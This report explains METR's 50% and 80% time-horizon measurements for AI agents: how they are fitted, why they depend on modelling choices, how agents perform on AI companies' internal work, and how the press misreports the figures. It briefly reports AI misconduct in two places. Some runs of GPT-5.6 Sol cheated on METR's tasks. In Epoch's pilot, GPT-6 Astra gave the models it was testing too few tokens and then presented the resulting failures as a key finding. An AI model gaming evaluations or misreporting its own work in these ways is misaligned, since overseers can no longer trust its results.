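| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 3.9 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 h | 25 min | 5.5 | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 h (2.7–10.4 h) | 49 min (21–105 min) | 6.0 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 h (3.3–13.6 h) | 66 min (32–132 min) | 5.4 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 h (5.3–61 h) | 70 min (27–170 min) | 10.3 | 0.59 |
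| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 h (3.9–11.6 h) | 90 min (52–159 min) | 4.3 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 h (3.1–12.8 h) | 54 min (24–109 min) | 6.3 | 0.75 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 h (8.5–55 h) | 3.1 h (1.6–6.7 h) | 5.6 | 0.80 |

Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and the early Mythos Preview in April 2026, the 50% and 80% horizons both grew about 7.5 times, so the ratio between them stayed about the same. This comparison is rough because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable and tested the two models on different task sets. However, METR found that the larger set generally moved its estimates by less than their margins of error.

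Opus 4.6 has twice the 50% horizon of GPT-5.2, but its 80% horizon is only four minutes longer. Gemini 3.1 Pro has about half of Opus 4.6's 50% horizon but a longer 80% horizon. Gemini's fitted success rate is higher than Opus's on tasks shorter than about 2 hours 15 minutes and lower on longer ones, but the intervals for their 80% horizons overlap almost completely.

METR's own summary can also mislead. According to Metavert, METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 gave the best public models time horizons of about 12 hours at 50% success and 1.5 hours at 80%. The 12-hour figure and its interval match Opus 4.6, while the 1.5-hour figure matches Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the two figures seem to describe different models.

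These ratios allow rough estimates of the 80% horizon for newer models. GPT-6 Astra's reported 50% horizon is a working week, or about 40 hours. If its ratio is within the range of the recent models above, its 80% horizon would be between 4 and 9 hours.

For some models, the time horizon depends more on how cheating is counted than on the success level. METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon at 11.3 hours if runs that cheated count as failures, 71 hours if they are excluded, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement, and it gave no 80% figure. Sol is an extreme case, but in the work for the risk report, reviewers also rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

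### How easy tasks flatten the curve

The logistic curve has only two adjustable numbers, h and β, so an agent's results on tasks of one length affect its predicted success at every other length. In a January 2026 post for METR, Thomas Kwa explains that an agent's 80% horizon can fall when the agent improves on long tasks that it completes about 20% of the time, because raising the far end of the curve makes the whole curve less steep. Kwa, one of the original study's main authors, calls the 80% horizon "kind of an afterthought" and recommends more flexible curves when there are enough tasks to fit them.

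Failures on very short tasks have a stronger effect. Suppose a steep curve predicts 99.9% success on a group of trivial tasks, and the agent actually succeeds on 90%. The fitting method scores a curve by the logarithm of the probability it gave to each outcome. The average score per run is

$$0.9\ln(0.999)+0.1\ln(0.001)\approx-0.692$$

A curve that predicted a 50% chance of success on each of those tasks would score ln(0.5), or −0.693. One failure in ten is enough to make near-certain predictions of success score just as badly. The software fits a flatter curve to avoid this penalty, which raises a strong agent's 50% horizon and lowers its 80% horizon.

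Opus 4.6 shows how large the effect can be. When METR's analyst removed the model's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. The ratio between the two dropped from ten to less than five, although the model's results on tasks of an hour or more had not changed. The failures on easy tasks were real, and a user should care about them, but they don't show that Opus 4.6 is undependable on one-hour tasks.

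The analyst tried eleven other ways of fitting the curve. Some capped success at 99.5%, so that an occasional failure on a trivial task has less effect on the fit. Others used curves with thicker tails, or averaged results over tasks of similar length without assuming a shape for the curve. Reasonable alternatives lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

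The analyst compared the methods by leaving out one family of tasks at a time, fitting each curve to the rest and predicting the results on the missing family. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all models predicted best. On that curve, Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 8.4 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1.6 hours, a ratio of about 5. With a shared slope, this ratio is the same for every model, and the models rank in the same order at 50% and 80%. Because the shared slope predicts unseen tasks better, the differences between the slopes in the table are probably mostly noise, including Gemini's apparent advantage on shorter tasks.

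Random errors in the task lengths widen the gap too. If a researcher estimates that a two-hour task takes 20 minutes, an agent's failures on it count as failures on a 20-minute task. METR's analyst added more random error to the lengths, measured how far the horizons moved, and extrapolated back to zero error. The correction cut Opus 4.6's 50% horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes and raised its 80% horizon to 1 hour 16 minutes, a ratio of 6. For recent models generally, the correction to 80% horizons might be 20%, but the analyst couldn't rule out anything from zero to 50%.

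An error that affects all task lengths equally doesn't change the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons. ErnestScribbler calculates that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower both horizons by a factor of 2.3.

Excluding the public tasks somewhat shortens the 80% horizon for most recent models. Opus 4.6's falls from 70 minutes to about 51.

### Failure rates that stay constant or decline

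METR's curve describes how success falls with task length but doesn't explain why. A possible mechanism comes from Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* Suppose an agent runs a fixed risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, measured in human working time, and a single such mistake ruins the task. Success then decays like a radioactive substance, with the 50% horizon as its half-life:

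$$p(t)=2^{-t/h},\qquad\text{horizon at level }p=h\,\frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}$$

Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with an 80% chance on a one-hour task has a 64% chance on a two-hour task. The 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about 1/7 of it, and the 99% horizon about 1/69 of it.

Ord's model gives a simple reason why an agent that can do a day's work can't necessarily do two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of completing each day's part of a two-day job, it has a 25% chance of completing both. The model also needs only one adjustable number, while METR's curve needs two. Ord compared the decay curves with METR's results for six agents by eye and judged that they fitted about as well as METR's curves overall, better for some agents and worse for others. He called for a formal comparison.

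The pairs of 50% and 80% horizons published since Ord's analysis are evidence against a constant failure rate. Ord had only Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio of 3.9 to compare with the predicted 3.1, and the difference was within the margin of error. All seven later models in the table have higher ratios, between 4.3 and 10.3. Flattened curves explain some of the increase, but the ratio for Opus 4.6 is still about 5 with a shared slope.

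Ord dropped the constant rate in February 2026. The reason, explained by Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, was a new analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data. This curve has a second adjustable number, k, which lets the risk per minute change during a task:

$$p(t)=2^{-(t/h)^{k}}$$

The risk of failure is constant when k = 1 and falls as the task goes on when k is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were clearly below 1 for every model, and most were around 0.6. At 0.6, the 50% horizon is about 6.6 times the 80% horizon, which is much closer to the published pairs. The value of k hardly changed from older to newer models, so newer agents' longer horizons come from a lower risk of failure throughout a task.

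The data aren't enough to tell whether the Weibull curve or METR's logistic curve fits better. Ord reports that the logistic curve fitted slightly better in Hamilton's comparison. In METR's test on unseen task families, the two curves did similarly well.

Hamilton estimated k at 0.37 for METR's human contractors, who succeeded on about half of the tasks lasting an hour and a half. Together, these figures would put their 80% horizon at roughly four minutes. Kwa says that contractors often failed for reasons unrelated to the task, so this surely understates their reliability. Still, the estimate is a reason not to treat a 70-minute figure as proof that an agent is hopelessly unreliable.

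The failure rate can decline without agents becoming more careful or settling into a task. Ord had pointed out in the 2025 paper that a mixture of tasks produces the same decline, even if each task has its own constant risk of failure. As tasks get longer, the successes come increasingly from the easier ones, so the average success rate falls more slowly than it would for a single kind of task.

### Equally long tasks of unequal difficulty

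The most serious criticism of METR's 80% horizons, that they are about ten times too long, also stems from differences in task difficulty. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) reanalysed the data with a statistical model that gives each task its own difficulty. Moss distinguished two meanings of an 80% horizon. One is the task length at which an agent has an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty for that length, and the other is the length at which it has an 80% chance on a randomly chosen task of that length.

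An agent's average success rate across one-hour tasks can be lower than its chance on a one-hour task of average difficulty, because harder tasks lower the average more than easier tasks raise it. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance on a one-hour task of average difficulty. Its chance might be 97% on an easier one-hour task and 35% on one that is harder by the same amount on the logistic scale. These average only 66%. The effect disappears at 50%, where the same shifts in difficulty give 88% and 12%, which average 50%.

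For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss's model gave an 80% horizon of 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty and less than one minute on randomly chosen tasks. METR's estimate was 15 minutes. Moss argued that METR had in effect measured the horizon for tasks of average difficulty, but that a user who doesn't know how hard a task will be needs the horizon for randomly chosen ones.

Moss is right about what the user needs, but the criticism of METR's method is mistaken. In the comments, Kwa and Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, replied that METR never calculates an average difficulty. It fits its curve to all runs on all tasks, so the spread in difficulty already makes the curve flatter. Moss accepted that the description of METR's method had been wrong, but doubted that the method matches the random-task definition exactly.

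Barry built a separate model using the random-task definition, and its 80% horizons for recent AI models were about twice METR's. Moss's were around a tenth of METR's. Barry suspects the difference comes from tasks whose lengths researchers only estimated. Moss included them when measuring how much difficulty varies, so errors in the estimates would look like real variation. Such a large disagreement over one data set suggests that 80% horizons depend heavily on the analyst's assumptions, and Moss made a similar point in the discussion.

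Nguyen and Fithian offered a way to settle such disputes in October 2026. They fitted several statistical models to part of METR's data, which covers 228 tasks and 26 AI models, and tested them on task families they had held back. One of their scores tests the 80% horizon directly. Each failure on a task shorter than the horizon adds 0.8 penalty points, and each success on a longer task adds 0.2. If an agent's success rate at some task length is s, the average penalty at that length is 0.8(1 − s) if the horizon is longer and 0.2s if it is shorter. The two are equal at s = 0.8, so the penalty is lowest when the horizon is set at the length where the agent's true success rate is 80%.

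They used the logistic curve with a shared slope as their baseline, since it had beaten METR's standard version on 11 of 12 measures, and tested two alternatives against it. One replaces the straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of task length with a spline, a flexible curve that all the AI models share. The other adds item response theory, which gives each task its own difficulty, and averages over the spread of difficulties to predict success on a new task. Both beat the baseline on all 12 measures, including those for the 80% horizon.

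Most of the improvement came from models of the GPT-4 era, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, all three curves are nearly the same. The item response model allows for differences in difficulty, as Moss's model does. Its agreement with a plain logistic curve is therefore good evidence that the 80% horizons of recent models aren't ten times too long.

Nguyen and Fithian's results give another reason for caution about the shorter 80% horizons. They found that task length hardly affects difficulty for AI on tasks of 2 to 30 minutes. If an agent's success rate in that range is close to 80%, a small improvement could move its 80% horizon from a few minutes to half an hour. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes is near the top of the range.

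They also checked how often repeated runs on the same task agreed. If an agent's chance of success depended only on a task's length, all its runs on a task would have the same outcome about 60% of the time. The actual figure was 83%. So an 80% horizon, like a 50% one, doesn't give the chance of success on a particular task.

### Extrapolating to 99%

Kwa notes that some work is worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, because mistakes are costly or hard to spot. METR publishes no horizon for such levels, but anyone can put 99% into the formulas. For GPT-5, starting from its 50% horizon of 137 minutes, they give:

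| Success level | Logistic curve (slope 0.81) | Constant failure rate | Weibull curve (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 25 min | 44 min | 21 min |
| 90% | 9 min | 21 min | 6 min |
| 99% | 29 seconds | 2 min | 7 seconds |
| 99.9% | 1.7 seconds | 12 seconds | 0.15 seconds |

The estimates differ by a factor of about 2 at 80%, 17 at 99% and nearly 80 at 99.9%. Knowing the 80% horizon exactly wouldn't help much in estimating the 99% horizon. A Weibull curve with k = 0.67 and the logistic curve both pass through GPT-5's two published figures, but the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at 14 seconds and the logistic curve puts it at 29. On Hamilton's fits, according to Ord, the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as the logistic one. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because its mechanism is more plausible, but concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

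The logistic curve can also give absurd results at the 99% level. It implies a 99% horizon of 38 seconds for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but 19 seconds for Opus 4.6, which came out a year later and has a 50% horizon 12 times as long. Opus 4.6 gets the shorter 99% horizon only because its fitted curve is flatter. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which calculates 50% and 80% horizons for mathematical programming problems, treats the logistic curve as a convenient summary of the data and warns against interpreting it as a mechanism.

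A 99.9% horizon may not exist. All three curves approach 100% as tasks become very short. But if an agent fails one trivial task in 200, as in METR's version with a ceiling of 99.5%, no task is short enough for it to reach 99.9%. METR's analyst took the idea for that ceiling from research on human reliability, which suggests that people fail between one in 200 and one in 100 trivial tasks.

Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon directly would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths. So many are needed because an agent with a true success rate of 99% would pass 300 random tasks in a row about 5% of the time. Even an agent that never failed would therefore need about 300 tasks to show, at the usual 95% confidence level, that its success rate is above 99%. METR's January 2026 set had 228 tasks in total, with lengths from one second to 30 hours.

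Running fewer tasks more often wouldn't solve the problem, because repeated runs of the same task usually have the same outcome. Six runs of each of 50 tasks therefore provide much less information about how the agent would do on new tasks than one run of each of 300. Kwa also wants the tasks to be varied and realistic, because a narrow set might not include the kind of task the agent fails at in actual use.

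Measuring a 99% horizon also requires that almost none of the tasks be faulty. If 2% of them have a broken checker or an impossible instruction, a perfect agent scores 98% at every task length, and its estimated 99% horizon is zero. Kwa says the share of faulty tasks would have to be far below 1%. Existing benchmarks can fall far short of this, as the faulty airline tasks in τ-bench show.

METR expects the true horizons at higher success levels to grow at about the same rate as the 50% and 80% ones. This would happen if the curve kept its shape as agents improved, because every horizon would then lengthen by the same factor. From that shared rate, a user could estimate how fast the 99% horizon is growing, but not whether it is currently seven seconds or two minutes.

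Even a precisely measured 99% horizon would describe only the average success rate across tasks of a given length. GPT-5 completed some tasks near its 50% horizon on every run, so it may well be highly dependable on particular two-hour tasks, even though its estimated 99% horizon is half a minute.

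## Success rates measured on AI companies' own work

The work people delegate to agents often lacks the clear instructions and fixed checker of a benchmark task. In autumn 2026, OpenAI, Google and the research organisation Epoch AI published evidence on how well agents do the work of these organisations' own staff. Agents finished far less of it unaided than METR's time horizons suggest, though part of the gap may come from how the companies timed and scored the tasks.

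### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, includes estimates of how often agents complete the tasks its researchers give them without anyone stepping in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures for two bands of task length:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
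|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success varied more with the type of work than with its length. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unaided 79% of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when they wrote code for inference and serving (running finished models for users). That gap is 54 percentage points, compared with 11 between the two length bands in October.

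OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), an earlier post with the same main title, explains how the company measured success at that stage. An "agentic classifier", an AI system that works through several steps, judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long it estimated a person would need. Its charts left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, and the trend chart also left out points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. OpenAI updated the method for the November comparison, so some of these details may have changed.

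Leaving out uncertain outcomes could shift the results a lot. Suppose the classifier labels 30 of 100 tasks as uncertain and 46% of the other 70 as successes. The true success rate could then be anywhere from 32% to 62%. METR's scores and task lengths are more reliable, since people review suspicious runs and have timed most of the tasks.

"Without intervention" is also a strict standard. In the September data, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour band needed at least one intervention. If that was still true in October, when agents completed 35% of the tasks in that band unaided, they completed more than 70% in total, with or without help. Udinmwen (2026), in *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, reports the 25% unaided success rate for inference code as failure on 75% of tasks, but some of those tasks may well have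 succeeded after a researcher corrected the agent.

OpenAI's September post also announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is consistent with the 35% figure because the definition assumes supervision and sets no success rate. It would be badly wrong to infer that agents usually finish several days' work alone.

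Researchers still use the agents heavily. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October they ran agents for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount to have frontier agents for three months. But the people OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". An agent that fails half the time can be very useful to an expert who notices the failures and can start another run.

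### Epoch's employee standard

Epoch AI studies trends in AI, and its staff design charts, analyse data and plan research projects. For *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six leading models real tasks of this kind in October. They marked the results against a rubric listing what they would require from an employee. A score of 100% meant Epoch could safely automate the task.

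Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. That doesn't mean they had a 65% chance of success, since work that meets most requirements can still be unusable. Hong and colleagues say they would have rejected or sent back every piece of this work if a person had submitted it.

In a pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models, and someone reading only its write-up might have believed it. Fable 5.1 had a more visible problem with graphic design. Despite having many examples of Epoch's style, it crammed so much into a chart that nothing in it was clear.

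Epoch had already dropped the basic chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable chart on the first try "most of the time". Epoch now partly automates that step. A bad chart is quick to spot and replace, so a success rate well below 99% is good enough for this work.

Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the employee standard. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The results show that the best benchmark scores in November didn't guarantee work that an employer would accept unrevised. They don't give a general failure rate, because the tests cover one small organisation's work and its standard is high.

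### Naam's comparison

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam uses the companies' data to argue that popular forecasts greatly exaggerate what AI can do. He reports that estimates of METR's 80% horizon are 33 times as long as the 80% horizon for work inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as that for work inside Google. For *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, he gives ratios of 111 and 114.

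Naam's Google data come from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. Google's accompanying *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, and says that some components are becoming automated but people remain involved. This fits a low rate of unaided success, though other factors, such as a shortage of computing power, could also limit acceleration.

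The METR side of the comparison is also an estimate, because Naam converted ECI scores into time horizons instead of using measured horizons. Such a conversion takes the relation between ECI scores and measured horizons from models that have both, and extends it to stronger models. It is least certain for the newest models, whose long horizons METR's older task set couldn't measure reliably.

For the best model available on 1 September, the conversion gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam says this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. If Naam used the same internal figures for the smaller ratios, which compare matching models, the estimated METR horizons in those comparisons are 6.6 hours for OpenAI and 6.2 hours for Google.

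The 26.7-hour figure looks too long. METR measured an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in April. If that doubled every 3.6 months, it would have reached about 8 hours by September. The matched estimates are more plausible. GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon is roughly 4 to 9 hours, which is 20 to 45 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. So the objection that the ECI is a poor measure, one of three discussed in Naam's post, weakens the ratios of 133 and 177 but not the ratio of 33.

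### How firm are the 12 minutes?

OpenAI's two length bands are enough to draw a rough curve. Assume that tasks in each band cluster around its geometric middle, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and that success follows METR's logistic formula. The slope for October is then

$$\beta=\frac{\ln(0.65/0.35)-\ln(0.54/0.46)}{\ln 2}=\frac{0.619-0.160}{0.693}\approx 0.66$$

The same formula gives the horizons:

| | March | October |
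|---|---|---|
| Slope | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
| 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min |

The 16-minute estimate is close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratios imply. But it depends on a long extrapolation from tasks of two hours or more, so small errors in the success rates change it greatly. If the October success rates were 48% and 33% instead of 46% and 35%, the 80% horizon would be 34 minutes. If they were 44% and 37%, it would be under 4 minutes.

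The 50% horizon is much less sensitive, and the gap there is smaller but still large. The reported 50% horizon for GPT-6 Astra is a working week, about 18 times as long as 2 hours 13 minutes.

Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. The rough curves show something similar from March to October, when the 80% horizon rose by only about 30%. Over the same period, the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6, doubling about every five months, which is not far from METR's figure of 3.6 months. Success rose so much on the longer tasks that the curve flattened, which held back the 80% horizon. The 80% figures therefore understate how much the agents improved.

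### Impossible tasks and other explanations

Naam also lists the objection that some of the tasks are impossible. For example, a researcher might ask an agent to repair a system that it has no permission to change. Ordinary work includes such tasks, which benchmark developers try to remove.

A modest share of impossible tasks can cut an agent's measured 80% horizon from hours to minutes. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours and a slope of 0.8 (typical of recent models) has an 80% horizon of about 7 hours and completes nearly 99% of 12-minute tasks. If 19% of the tasks it receives are impossible, its measured success rate on 12-minute tasks drops to 80%, so its measured 80% horizon falls to 12 minutes.

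Impossible tasks alone can't explain OpenAI's results, though. If 19% of tasks were impossible, that agent would still complete about 72% of three-hour tasks, but OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks in the band around that length. For that agent to complete only 46%, nearly half of the three-hour tasks would have to be impossible. That seems too many, unless "impossible" also covers every request too vague to complete without a follow-up question.

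METR and OpenAI may base their task lengths on people who differ in how well they know the software, which could explain more of the gap. METR's lengths come mostly from contractors new to the software, who took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers in a small comparison by METR. OpenAI's September post refers to the time "a human" would take. If that human is an OpenAI researcher who knows the systems, a 12-minute task at OpenAI might take a contractor 1 to 3.6 hours, and the 33-fold gap would shrink to between 2-fold and 7-fold. At the 50% level, OpenAI's 2 hours 13 minutes would become 11 to 40 hours, and the top of that range just reaches METR's figure of a working week.

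If OpenAI's estimates instead describe a newcomer's time, this adjustment no longer applies. Ordinary timing errors are too small to take its place, since ErnestScribbler estimates that they would change METR's horizons by a factor of only about 2.3.

The tasks that researchers choose to delegate also change. As agents improve, researchers may give them harder tasks of the same length, in which case OpenAI's figures understate the progress. Researchers may also learn which tasks agents do well and delegate more of those, in which case the figures overstate it. OpenAI warns that changes in delegation could have affected the trend. Suppose researchers delegate only the monitoring of training runs and the writing of inference code, with the success rates that OpenAI reported. If monitoring rises from 40% to 60% of the tasks, overall success rises from 47% to 57%, although no agent has improved.

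Nobody knows which effect was stronger between March and October. Separating them would require testing each new model on the same set of real tasks. Epoch's tests come closer to that, but Epoch drops tasks once AI can do them, which will hold its average down.

Naam's remaining objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies. That would affect the comparison with the best model available on 1 September more than the matched comparison. Anthropic hasn't published comparable success rates, but it has estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. According to The Rundown AI, leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Readers can infer little from this estimate about how often an attempt fails.

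Some of the gap is probably real. Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers, but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Epoch's results also show better work on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. Real research involves more open-ended work than METR's original tasks did.

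For a task of two to four hours delegated at OpenAI in October, the best single estimate is still that an agent had a little under an even chance of finishing without help. It is much harder to say what length of task would give an 80% chance. Even on training-run monitoring, where agents did better than on the other type of work, they needed help or failed about one time in five. These success rates also cover many different tasks, with no record of the same task being repeated, so they can't show whether an agent that failed would have succeeded on a second attempt.

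## How the press and users read these figures

Most people learn about these figures from news reports, newsletters and social media, which leave out much of the technical detail. METR's time horizon is the easiest to trace from source to headline because so many journalists have written about it. In February 2026, MIT Technology Review called METR's chart "the most misunderstood graph in AI". The magazine wrote about the chart again in November, when METR updated it, and Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises that article. According to Newsroom America's fuller account, the magazine blamed the misreadings on the complexity of METR's measures.

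### From METR's chart to the headlines

METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its time-horizon chart on 20 February 2026. Five days later, Sky News reported the result to a general audience and kept most of the important details. *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), the version on the website of the radio station Coast FM, explains that the chart shows the length of task an AI completes half the time. It adds that even an 80% success rate would be well below what a company needs for full automation. METR's Joel Becker told Sky News that staff were increasingly nervous about the measurements they were publishing.

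The report also warned that a few small tweaks to METR's tests might have changed the result. This proved right six days later, when METR corrected the mistaken penalty in its software and its first estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from more than 14 hours to about 12.

The report was too pessimistic when it argued that a business wouldn't last long if it handed its operations to an AI that completes a task half the time. The 50% success rate applies only to tasks as long as the horizon. On METR's curve for Opus 4.6, the predicted success rate is 81% for a one-hour software task and 93% for a ten-minute one. A firm that delegated only ten-minute tasks would still have to catch failures, but in about one task in 14 rather than one in two.

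Other writers reported the same result with varying care. Cotra, who works at METR, gave the 50% level and the full interval in a post of 5 March and told readers not to take the 12 hours literally. Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood*, argued that when a measure becomes a meme, it loses precision as it gains popularity. His own introduction is an example, because it says Anthropic's latest model could complete computing tasks that take people more than 14 hours, but omits the 50% level and gives an estimate that METR had lowered two weeks earlier.

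The New York Times visited METR's office in April for an article that The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, republished as *How do you measure an AI boom?* The article reports that the length of task an agent could complete "reliably" had been doubling about every seven months, and more recently every three to four. It doesn't mention the 50% success rate or a confidence interval.

That sentence is nearly right about the growth rate. The 50% and 80% horizons have doubled at almost the same rate, so a reader who takes "reliably" to mean four times out of five gets the correct trend. But the same reader would overestimate the length of task a model can do reliably if they looked up its 50% horizon. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models the article names, had a 50% horizon of 4.9 hours and an 80% horizon of 49 minutes. If "reliably" means 19 times out of 20, METR's curve gives a horizon of six or seven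 minutes, though nobody has measured that figure directly.

The article is careful elsewhere, stating that the chart covers only programming and AI research and doesn't measure how many jobs AI could displace.

The next round of coverage came from social media, after METR reported on 8 May a time horizon of about 17 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, just beyond what its tasks could measure reliably. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus describes a flood of alarmed posts and quotes a joke that extended the trend until horizons reached 580 times the age of the universe. The forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that Mythos had "broken" the graph.

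Marcus answered that METR's announcement was about 50% success, and that the same tasks would leave plenty of room to measure 80% success. The published figures support him, since the model's 80% horizon was 3.1 hours, well within the range of METR's tasks. But he went too far in adding that a graph of 50% success is no guide to reliability at all. METR's 50% and 80% horizons had both grown about 7.5 times since GPT-5, so the 50% graph gave a fair idea of how fast the 80% horizon was growing.

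Coverage of METR's November update shows how one article can mix two success levels. Kinniment and colleagues state in the update's title that capabilities are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Two days later, Faisal wrote in a headline that AI could finish a week's worth of human work but still failed "the judgment test". The article gives no success rate for the week's work, but further down it correctly labels Naam's figures for real work at Google and OpenAI, about 9 and 16 minutes, as 80% horizons.

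A reader who compares the two numbers would conclude that agents do about 150 times worse on OpenAI's real work than on METR's tasks, because a 40-hour week is 150 times 16 minutes. Naam reports a 33-fold gap for OpenAI when both figures are taken at the 80% level. Faisal also lists Naam's two ratios in the opposite order to the companies, so 33 appears to be Google's ratio and 41 OpenAI's.

Faisal and Newsroom America both say that METR's original chart showed task length doubling every four months. The original study found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, and the four-month rate applies only to the more recent models. Readers who relied on these two accounts would not learn that the doubling had sped up.

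| Report | Chance of success | Uncertainty | Kind of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coast FM (Sky News), February | 50%, also mentions 80% | "Extremely large" range, no numbers | Software |
| Cotra, March | About half the time | 5.3 to 66 hours | Software |
| Thompson's introduction, March | Missing | Missing | Computing |
| The Star (New York Times), April | "Reliably" | Missing | Programming and AI research |
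| Marcus, May | 50%, also mentions 80% | Missing | Software |
| Newsroom America, November | Missing | Missing | Separates checkable tasks from judgement |
| Faisal, November | Missing for METR, 80% for the companies | Notes that most task lengths are estimates | Separates checkable tasks from judgement |

Every report mentioned the kind of task, perhaps because that takes only one word, "software". Explaining the success level takes a sentence, and explaining the interval takes two.

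Articles that criticise these figures can still describe them accurately. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises METR for using contrived tasks and timing a small, biased sample of people, but it correctly states that the chart shows tasks that models complete 50% of the time.

Reports of other figures omit different details. xAI's claim to have the smartest AI left out the number of attempts behind its chart, which used 64 votes per question. The Rundown AI reported in a November headline that OpenAI's agents finish nearly half of tasks, but that figure covered only tasks of two to four hours, done without human help. The rate for longer tasks was lower.

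### The misreadings that METR rejects

Thomas Kwa's January 2026 post for METR, which also discusses the 80% horizon, lists common misreadings of time horizons. The first misreading is that a time horizon measures how long an agent can work unattended. METR also addresses this in the first question of its FAQ, where it answers "No". Agents usually work faster than people, so an agent might need only two or three hours for a task that takes a person 12.

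The Times article could lead readers to make this mistake, because it says people want to know how long an agent can work before getting stuck. Running time is a separate quantity, and a high total is little evidence that an agent succeeds reliably. In October, OpenAI's researchers each ran agents for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day, but those agents failed or needed help on more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks.

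Kwa also rejects the idea that a horizon of X hours means people can delegate any task shorter than X hours, because some work needs a success rate of 98% or more. Opus 4.6 has a 12-hour horizon, but on METR's curve it fails almost one in five one-hour tasks.

A doubled time horizon does not mean twice as much automation. Kwa expects a better agent to fail in more complicated ways, so a person would need longer to help it each time. Suppose an agent needs help four times during a project, for 15 minutes each time, and its successor needs help twice, for 30 minutes each time. The supervisor spends an hour helping in both cases. Kwa says that to measure how much faster people work with an agent, researchers would have to record the time people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking the output and doing parts of the work themselves.

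Readers also often apply the number to other kinds of work. METR's follow-up research found horizons for mathematics fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models saw the screen poorly. If that ratio applied to Opus 4.5, its horizon of nearly five hours would be 3 to 7 minutes. Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the physical world at about 2 minutes. Even within software, human effort doesn't always predict how hard a task is for an agent. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, and Kwa doesn't know why.

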